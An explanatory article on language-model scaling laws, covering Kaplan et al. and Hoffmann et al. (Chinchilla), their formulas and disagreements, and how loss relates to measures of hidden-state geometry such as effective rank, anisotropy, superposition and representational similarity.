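# Scaling laws for loss and the internal geometry of language models

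## Loss, compute and the geometry of hidden states

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a machine-learning model's error to its number of adjustable parameters and the amount of data and computation used to train it. For language models, the error is the average loss when predicting the next piece of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls smoothly with scale and hardly depends on the network's shape. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) worked out how to split a compute budget between parameters and data.

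While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers call the arrangement of these states relative to one another the model's representation geometry. Scaling laws have no term for this geometry, and it is an open and partly empirical question how much we can infer about it from a known or predicted loss.

### From a token to a loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models of Kaplan and colleagues had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, a model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of identical layers. A transformer is easiest to understand by following one token through the layers, such as "is" at the end of "The capital of France is".

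The model looks up "is" in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. That vector is the token's first hidden state, and it contains no information about France yet. Its length is the model's width, which ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

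Each layer then makes two additions to it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. An attention block computes a weighted mixture of information from the hidden states at this and earlier positions and adds it to the vector, which is how "capital" and "France" come to affect the position of "is". A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at that one position and adds the result. With $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$:

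$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

The final hidden state is the sum of the original embedding and every layer's contribution. Each token has one hidden state per layer, so any claim about a model's geometry has to specify the layer.

After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state, and the unembedding matrix converts it into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. Each logit is the dot product of the normalised hidden state with that entry's row of the matrix. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes these steps as $p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$, where $h_L$ is the last layer's hidden state, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and LN is the normalisation.

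As a toy example, suppose a model has width 2, a normalised final hidden state of $(2, 1)$, and a vocabulary of three tokens with unembedding rows $(1, 0)$ for "Paris", $(0, 1)$ for "Lyon" and $(-1, 0)$ for "banana". The logits are 2, 1 and −2, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "Paris" follows, the toy model's loss is $-\ln 0.72 \approx 0.33$; if "Lyon" follows, it is about 1.33. The unit is the nat. Averaging over all the tokens of a test text gives the figure that scaling laws predict, and exponentiating reverses the logarithm: an average loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ for the correct token. ("Typical" here means the geometric mean.)

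Models with the same average loss can have very different losses on individual tokens. Suppose one model gives each of two correct tokens a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats on each. Another gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 1.0, for losses of 1.39 and 0. Both models average 0.69 nats. A large test set leaves far more room for such differences. A fall of 0.01 nats in the average might come from an improvement of 0.01 nats on every token or of a full nat on one token in a hundred.

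### Compute and power laws

Training compute, $C$, is the number of floating-point operations used in a training run. For each token, predicting takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. The total is therefore $C \approx 6ND$ for $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

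A power law has the form $L = aX^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the loss and $X$ might be parameters, tokens or compute. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln L = \ln a - \alpha \ln X,$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. On log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, a power law is therefore a straight line. Multiplying $X$ by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$. A loss of 3.0 falls to 2.67, and after another tenfold increase to 2.38.

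The straight line cannot continue forever, because natural text is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce the loss to zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data but noted that the line must eventually level off.

### Measuring the arrangement of hidden states

Recording one vector for each of a thousand sentences at a chosen layer of a model gives a cloud of a thousand points in a space with as many dimensions as the model's width. Researchers describe this cloud with a few different measures, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from wrongly treating them as interchangeable.

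Effective rank measures how many directions a cloud or a matrix uses in practice. The calculation starts from the singular values $\sigma_k$, which give the size of a matrix along each of its perpendicular principal directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_k$, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

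Singular values of 1, 1, 1, 1 give an effective rank of 4. Values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 give about 1.2, although the ordinary rank, which counts every non-zero value, is 4 in both cases. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to the unembedding matrix and divides by the largest possible value, so that models of different widths share a scale. Some papers use a different spectrum. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the centred data's singular values. Squaring makes unequal values more unequal. A spectrum of 2, 1, 1, 1 has an effective rank of 3.8 before squaring and 3.2 after, so effective ranks from two papers may not be comparable.

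Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it as the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so evenly spread vectors average about 0. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Ethayarajh found an average of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, which means the vectors for all words lay in a narrow cone. Other cosine similarities should be interpreted relative to this baseline. A similarity of 0.95 between two uses of the same word would be high if vectors were evenly spread, but if random pairs average 0.99, the two uses are less similar than a typical random pair.

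The average cosine can itself be misleading. *All Bark and No Bite*, a 2021 study of "rogue dimensions", measured how much each coordinate contributed to it in four transformer models of width 768. In one layer, a single coordinate contributed 88 per cent of the total. Vectors in a narrow cone can also vary in many directions around their mean. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their mean, $(10, 0)$, is subtracted. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report an average cosine of 0.99 for both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B. At the layer they examined in each model, capturing 98 per cent of the variance around the mean took 2 directions for Qwen3-8B and 3,477 for OPT-6.7B.

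Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a model represents a feature, some property of the input such as "is written in French", as a direction in the space of hidden states, and that a hidden state is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a model represents more features than there are dimensions, so some feature directions are not perpendicular to each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this in very small networks by training them to compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when most were present at once. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

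Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so measuring along one feature's direction picks up 31 per cent of its neighbour whenever the neighbour is active. Interference stays low because sparse features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can filter out small false signals. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated type can still read each one back to a stated accuracy. Its simplest case stores two features in one dimension, one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. A decoder that keeps only the positive part recovers the first feature, one that keeps only the negative part recovers the second, and both fail only when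 the features occur together. As that becomes rarer, the unexplained variance goes to zero, whereas a purely linear decoder never explains more than half the variance of each feature.

The remaining measure, representational similarity, compares two models. Their coordinates have no common meaning and their widths may differ, so researchers compare distances instead. They give both models the same sentences, compute the distance between every pair of sentences within each model, and check whether pairs that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. This gives a global score, because it uses every pair. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which many papers use, is a global score that runs from 0 to 1. A local score uses only close neighbours, for instance by counting how many of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other.

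Representations can be similar locally but not globally, or the reverse. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, simulated 20 points in five groups. When they moved the groups but kept the arrangement within each one, local similarity was 1.00 and global similarity was 0.14. When they left the groups in place and shuffled the points within them, local similarity was −0.16 and global similarity was 0.93. Across 16 real models on web text, they measured a global similarity of about 0.53, but only about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods. Part of that gap may be arithmetic, because distances among near neighbours differ little and small disagreements therefore have a large effect on the correlation. Even so, the claim that two models represent language alike is ambiguous unless it specifies the scale of comparison.

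### Three questions that are easily confused

A plot of some geometric measure against model size bears directly only on whether geometry changes regularly with scale. Because larger models tend to have lower loss, the plot can also look like evidence about whether loss determines geometry and whether geometry helps predict behaviour beyond what loss already predicts.

Testing whether loss determines geometry requires comparing models at the same loss, and algebra answers part of the question without an experiment. Rotating the toy model's hidden state by 90 degrees, from $(2, 1)$ to $(-1, 2)$, and rotating the three unembedding rows with it leaves the logits at 2, 1 and −2. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the same holds for a whole transformer's stream of hidden states, so loss cannot determine the coordinates. Rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it can change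 only those measures above that depend on individual coordinates. Stretching can change the distances and angles too. Doubling the first coordinate of every hidden state, which turns $(2, 1)$ into $(4, 1)$, and halving the first coordinate of every unembedding row leaves the logits unchanged but alters the angles and distances between hidden states. Elhage and colleagues described the general method in 2022 for word embeddings, which is to apply an invertible matrix to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow. The normalisation steps in a real transformer restrict such stretching but don't rule it out, because each typically ends by multiplying every coordinate by a learned factor, which the next matrix can undo. Models with identical predictions can therefore have different geometries, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces such models and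 how much their geometries differ.

Even if loss does not in principle determine a model's geometry, geometry might still change regularly with scale. Developers train most models in similar ways, so some geometric quantity could rise smoothly as models grow, and forecasters could then fit a scaling law to it as they do for loss. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found no such pattern in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*. They tested ten open-weight models on four test sets, measuring how closely distances among hidden states resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Model size had a weak effect that changed direction. Depth within the model mattered more, with final layers often much more tree-like than middle ones, and model families of about the same size differed strongly. The study covers only one property in ten models, and others may change more regularly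 with size.

Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned 21 models on English examples and tested each in up to nine other languages. A local measure of how often a token's five nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the test scores, and the association remained after controlling for parameter count and model family. CKA showed no association with the scores in the same models. This is good evidence that the right geometric measure can help predict performance beyond what model size predicts. However, the study did not check whether a model's loss on non-English text would have predicted the scores just as well. Kulkarni and colleagues did compare a geometric measure with loss, on text unlike the training data, and found that loss was the more reliable predictor.

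Kaplan and colleagues presented their compute trend as reliable for extrapolating to larger budgets, and a developer can use such a curve to estimate a model's loss before training it. Interpretability methods depend instead on how the hidden states represent features. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a named property off the hidden states, works if the property lies along a direction with tolerable interference. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, relies on few features being active at once. The number of active features also affects how wide a layer must be. In the theoretical models that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear map that recovers every possible combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number active at once, while sparse optimisation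 needs a width only roughly proportional to that number. A developer can't work out from a loss forecast how many features are active at once or how much their directions overlap.

Holmström and colleagues found that one method for measuring how far a model shares representations across languages can give misleading scores. The method first keeps only the directions that hold 98 per cent of the variance. It gave the multilingual model BLOOM-7.1B a score of 0.79, but gave XGLM-4.5B, also multilingual, only 0.03. The mostly English OPT-6.7B also scored 0.03, although XGLM's results in other languages were close to BLOOM's and well above OPT's. The researchers traced the error to anisotropy. In some models, a couple of directions dominate the measurement, and the information that distinguishes languages lies mostly in the directions the method discards. An analyst who knew only the models' losses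 would have had no reason to expect the method to work on one and fail on another.

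## Kaplan et al. (2020): loss follows scale and hardly depends on shape

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss on unseen text. The text came from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. WebText2 holds about 23 billion tokens, and the smallest training sets contained 22 million.

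These counts leave out the embedding parameters. In a standard transformer of width $d$, each layer has about $4d^2$ parameters in its attention block and $8d^2$ in its feed-forward block, so a model with $n$ layers has

$$N \approx 12\,n\,d^2$$

A single layer of width 8 gives the smallest count, 768. An embedding table for that model would add another 400,000 numbers.

### Three power laws

Each law describes the loss when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful.

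| Scarce resource | Law | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | $L(N) = (8.8 \times 10^{13}/N)^{0.076}$ | 16 per cent lower |
| Training tokens | $L(D) = (5.4 \times 10^{13}/D)^{0.095}$ | 20 per cent lower |
| Compute | $L(C_{\min}) = (3.1 \times 10^{8}/C_{\min})^{0.050}$ | 11 per cent lower |

$C_{\min}$ is the compute, in petaflop-days, that a run would have needed at the batch size that uses the least compute. One petaflop-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. For one petaflop-day, the compute law gives a loss of $(3.1 \times 10^8)^{0.05} \approx 2.66$ nats. For ten, it gives 2.37. The gain is smaller than for ten times the parameters alone because ten times the compute is not enough for ten times the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that ten times the compute was best used on about five times the parameters and twice the data. Hoffmann and colleagues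 later revised this split.

A single formula covers the case where both parameters and data are limited:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

$\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ are the exponents for parameters and data, and $N_c$ and $D_c$ are the large constants from the table. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the formula becomes $L(N)$. With a fixed dataset, adding parameters eventually stops helping. By this formula, a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty in loss from limited data. The values of $N_c$ and $D_c$ depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, so Kaplan and colleagues attached no fundamental meaning to them.

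The exponents look small partly because they describe the whole loss, including the irreducible part that comes from the unpredictability of text. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their laws contradict each other at very large scale, and they used the point where the laws cross to make a rough guess of 1.7 nats for the irreducible part. If that is right, increasing compute from one petaflop-day to ten lowers the reducible part by 30 per cent, from 0.96 to 0.67 nats. Many later papers fit the irreducible loss as a separate term, so their exponents are larger and not directly comparable with Kaplan's.

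### The shape test

Depth and width appear in these laws only through $N$. To check that this was justified, Kaplan and colleagues held $N$ fixed and varied the shape. They changed the number of attention heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer), which does not affect $N$. They also changed the number of layers and the size of the feed-forward blocks, adjusting the width to keep $N$ constant. The loss changed by a few per cent over a wide range of shapes. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.

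In their most striking example, Kaplan and colleagues compared a model with 6 layers and a width of 4288 to one with 48 layers and a width of 1600, the shape of the largest GPT-2. The formula above gives these models 1.32 and 1.47 billion parameters, and they used $L(N)$ to correct for such small differences. The shallow model's loss came within 3 per cent of the deep one's.

Three per cent is small next to the effect of scale, but not negligible. At this size, $L(N)$ gives a loss of about 2.3 nats, so a full 3 per cent would be 0.07 nats, compared with the roughly 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues expected from a change of random seed. By their scaling laws, closing that gap would take about 1.5 times the parameters or 1.8 times the compute. If the irreducible loss is 1.7 nats, the gap would be about 12 per cent of the reducible loss.

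The pair also shows why it matters whether embeddings are included in the parameter count. The wide model's embedding table has about 215 million entries and the narrow model's has 80 million. When Kaplan and colleagues counted embeddings, depth seemed to affect the loss strongly. When they excluded embeddings, models of different depths followed the same trend, except those with fewer than two layers or extreme depth-to-width ratios.

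Kaplan and colleagues suggested that depth might matter so little because a deep transformer might behave like an ensemble of shallower ones, but they did not test this. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* by measuring how far each layer turns the hidden state. In Pythia-410m, an openly available model, the first and last layers turned it by close to 90 degrees, while the middle layers each turned it by roughly 26 degrees for 99.6 per cent of tokens. Across Pythia models, the angle for the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. This is evidence against the idea that extra layers build new levels of abstraction, because we would then expect the early layers to look the same in shallow and deep models.

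Successive updates mostly did not point in similar directions, though they should have if the small turns were ever finer steps along a smooth path. Liu and colleagues concluded that the middle layers each make a similar correction with a different error, and that the errors partly cancel. Averaging $\ell$ independent errors reduces their variance by a factor of $\ell$, which would make the depth-related part of the loss proportional to $1/\ell$. A fit to about 200 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth, which is consistent with this but not precise.

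If the $1/\ell$ rule holds, depth does matter, and going from 48 layers to 6 makes the depth-related error eight times larger. The loss stays nearly level because the extra width reduces a different error. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, write the loss as

$$L = \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}} + L_0$$

where $m$ is the width, $\ell$ is the number of layers, $L_0$ is the irreducible loss and the $c$'s are fitted constants. They attribute the width term to limited room for representing features and the depth term to imperfect processing of them. At a fixed parameter count, the sum of these two terms is lowest when $m/\ell = c_m/2c_\ell$, and any smooth curve is nearly flat around its minimum. For Hoffmann and colleagues' models they put the best ratio at about 64 and estimate that anything from 20 to 180 costs less than 5 per cent of the reducible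 loss. The 48-layer model, at 33, is within that range. The 6-layer model, at 715, is far outside it.

### Why equal loss does not imply similar internals

Kaplan et al. recorded losses but no hidden states, so their finding that shape barely affects loss does not show that shape barely affects what happens inside the model. That conclusion would also require models with nearly the same loss to have nearly the same internals, and the paper provides no evidence that they do. If anything, the finding counts against this premise, because the more shapes reach a given loss, the less anyone can infer about a model from its loss.

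Counting the embedding, each token has 7 hidden states in the 6-layer model and 49 in the 48-layer model, so there is no obvious way to pair up their layers. The hidden states can span up to 4288 dimensions in the 6-layer model and 1600 in the 48-layer model. If both models represented 3,000 features, each feature could have its own perpendicular direction in the 6-layer model, but some would have to overlap in the 48-layer model.

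This does not show that the two models were organised differently. The wide model may have left most of its extra directions unused, and the distances between sentences may have been much the same in both. Finding out requires measuring the hidden states, as other researchers have since done for wide and deep networks.

Liu and Gore's formula gives a more specific reason for caution. At the best shape, the width term is twice the depth term. Making the model relatively wider, so that $m/\ell$ doubles at the same parameter count, shrinks the width term by a factor of 1.26 and grows the depth term by a factor of 1.59. This makes the two terms equal but raises their sum by only 6 per cent. If the formula is right, one model can be limited mainly by how it represents features, and another with almost the same loss can be limited equally by how it represents and how it processes them. This is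 an inference from fitted losses, not from measurements inside a model, and Liu and Gore present their paper as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the shape test in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* and measured a second quantity alongside the loss. They trained small models on raw bytes of text, in 152 configurations across twelve parameter budgets from 0.3 to 50 million. For each model, they computed a single number that combines how strongly its outputs respond to slight changes in its input with how much the responses to different inputs overlap. At budgets of 10 million parameters and above, shapes with lower loss also had lower values of this number, with correlations of at least 0.95 within each budget. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were −0.19 and −0.06.

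So a quantity other than loss can track loss closely as shape varies, at least in some size ranges. But this one depends only on the function from input to output, so it is the same for any two models that compute the same function, even if they arrange their hidden states differently. For example, rotating or stretching the hidden states without changing the predictions would not affect it.

Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. Helium and nitrogen both follow that law closely under ordinary conditions, so they can have the same pressure even though their molecules differ. Similarly, two models with the same loss may differ in their internal geometry.

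### Where architecture does change the loss

In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) dispute that shape is unimportant even for loss. They argue that beyond a certain depth, extra layers do harm because the training signal reaching the earliest layers becomes too weak. At about 7 billion parameters, their model with 32 layers and a width of 4096 reached a loss of 2.298 nats, and their model with 64 layers and a width of 2816 reached 2.417. Both shapes are within the range where Liu and Gore consider the loss nearly flat.

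The deeper model had slightly fewer parameters by the count that matches its stated shape (the paper gives a higher count elsewhere), but Kaplan's law predicts that this would raise its loss by only about 0.01 nats. The training recipe is a more serious concern. Fahim and Karim list the same peak learning rate for every configuration, so the deep model may have needed different settings. They also ran each configuration only once, and some of their smaller comparisons are within plausible noise. At width 512, for example, models with 16, 24 and 32 layers had losses of 3.435, 3.468 and 3.441. The study gives reason to distrust shape independence for very deep models trained with a fixed recipe, but it supports little beyond that.

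Changing the type of network has a better-established effect. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. At equal parameter counts, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. A large LSTM could therefore have the same average loss as a smaller transformer while doing better early in the passage and worse later.

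Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the gap between LSTMs and transformers widens with scale. Their LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as their transformers to reach a loss 3.4 nats above the irreducible level, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats of it. The two families have different exponents, so no constant factor converts one curve into the other. But replacing a modern transformer's activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule with early versions hardly changed the exponent. A forecaster could account for changes of that kind by shifting the curve, but would have to fit a new curve for a new family.

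The largest of these models had only 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might improve the LSTMs. By contrast, a statistical fit to historical language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) suggested that changes in the exponents had contributed very little to progress. I give more weight to the controlled comparison because architecture and compute changed together in the historical record, which makes their effects hard to separate.

 

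Recurrent designs have also improved since the LSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs on models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. At equal compute, xLSTM had the lower loss throughout, but when they plotted loss against parameter count for the compute-optimal models, both families fell close to a single line. They attribute this to xLSTM's recurrent step, which takes less compute than attention on long texts, so the same compute budget trains a larger model. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and an xLSTM keeps only a running summary, yet the two can reach about the same loss at the same size.

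In the broadest comparison, an older study called *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models from ten architectures, all for the same number of steps. Between the "base" and "large" sizes, the standard transformer's loss fell from 1.75 to 1.61 nats. The loss of Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, fell only from 2.23 to 2.16. Rankings also changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, was slightly ahead of the standard one at the smallest size and behind it at the largest, although its largest version had fewer parameters.

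Tay and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tasks and found that models with equal pretraining loss could score very differently. A standard transformer, a Funnel Transformer (which shortens the sequence as it passes through the layers) and an MLP-Mixer (which mixes tokens without attention) all had a pretraining loss of 1.61 nats, but they scored 78.3, 68.0 and 58.9 on the SuperGLUE tasks. The standard transformer scored highest despite having about a quarter as many parameters as either of the others. Tay and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks require a model to compare different parts of its input, which some architectures are poorly equipped to do.

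## Hoffmann et al. (2022): how to split compute between parameters and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Because $C \approx 6ND$, doubling the parameters halves the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to add parameters, and for two years developers largely did so. Megatron-Turing NLG had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3 (530 billion compared with 175 billion) but was trained on slightly fewer tokens (270 billion compared with 300 billion).

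Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the best split from more than 400 training runs at DeepMind. Their models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

### Three estimates of the best split

All three of their methods assume that the best number of parameters follows a power law in compute, $N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^a$. Since compute is proportional to $N$ times the number of tokens $D$, the exponent for tokens is $1-a$.

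One method uses the envelope of many training curves. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each size of model four times, for lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and recorded each run's loss as compute increased. At each of 1,500 values of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss. A power law fitted to the model sizes of these runs, as a function of compute, had an exponent of 0.50.

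In another method, Hoffmann et al. compared models at equal compute. They fixed nine budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each. Loss was higher for the smallest models, which had too few parameters, and for the largest, which were trained on too little text. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to loss against model size and took its lowest point as the best size. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49.

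Finally, they fitted a formula for the loss to the results of both sets of runs and used it to calculate the best split, which gave 0.46.

| Estimate | Exponent $a$ | Parameters, for ten times the compute | Tokens, for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-curve envelope | 0.50 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Equal-compute profiles | 0.49 | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| Parametric fit | 0.46 | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |
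| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |

The disagreement with Kaplan grows with scale. For a thousand times the compute, an exponent of 0.50 implies a model 32 times larger, and an exponent of 0.73 implies one 155 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two recommendations at $10^{21}$ operations by training a model of 2.80 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, and one of 4.74 billion, close to Kaplan's, with the same ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

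### The loss formula

The formula behind the third method is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. $A/N^\alpha$ is the extra loss that even the best possible transformer with $N$ parameters would have. $B/D^\beta$ is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Hoffmann and colleagues reported $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

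The best split depends on how the last two terms trade off. At a fixed budget, 1 per cent more parameters means about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The parameter term then falls by $\alpha$ per cent and the data term rises by $\beta$ per cent. At the best split, these two changes cancel:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Replacing $D$ with $C/6N$ and solving for $N$ gives $N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the exponent is one half, and the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale.

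Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. For these values, the parameter term is 0.05 nats and the data term is 0.25 nats. Multiplying the parameter term by $\alpha$ and the data term by $\beta$ shows that a small percentage increase in tokens would have reduced the loss about four times as much as the same percentage increase in parameters.

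### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods give an optimal size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They say Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, though the $6ND$ rule gives a figure about 17 per cent higher for Chinchilla.

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 per cent, compared with Gopher's 54.4. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's training data, which was four times as large as Gopher's, was more likely to include passages from the language-modelling tests. They therefore gave more weight to MMLU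 and BIG-bench.

The comparison is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but it does not isolate the effect of the split between parameters and data. Chinchilla also had a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer and mixture of training text. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimiser and a more precise copy of the weights clearly lowered the loss by themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales.

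The improvement was also uneven. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Toxicity differed little between the models, even though Chinchilla had the lower loss. The researchers generated 25,000 samples from each model without a prompt and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. The averages were 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a difference the researchers considered negligible.

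### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' larger exponent partly to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. It usually climbs during a short warmup and then decays, and much of the final improvement in loss comes during the decay. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models, so a loss recorded partway through came from a model whose learning rate was still high. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short training runs look worse than they were. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the best split between parameters and data.

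Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first imitated Kaplan's setup and then corrected it step by step. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a large set of web text:

| Setup | Exponent $a$ | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
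|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer, the unembedding, out of their compute count. Looking up a token's embedding takes almost no compute, but multiplying a hidden state by the whole unembedding matrix takes a significant amount. The omission understated compute by roughly 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. Their warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the optimal training run for many small models. Because they updated the parameters only once per half-million tokens, small models on small compute budgets got only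 a few hundred updates.

Matching the decay to each run barely changed the exponent, and the last setup reproduced Hoffmann's result without any decay. This is strong evidence that the schedule was not the main cause. Porian and colleagues did find that decay lowered the loss itself, by more as compute grew. The size of each step in the table may depend on the order in which they made the corrections.

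Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They rewrote Hoffmann's formula to count only non-embedding parameters, as Kaplan had, and used it to simulate training curves for 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes. A power law fitted to these curves had an exponent of 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with a later set, although the law that generated the curves had an exponent of about 0.5.

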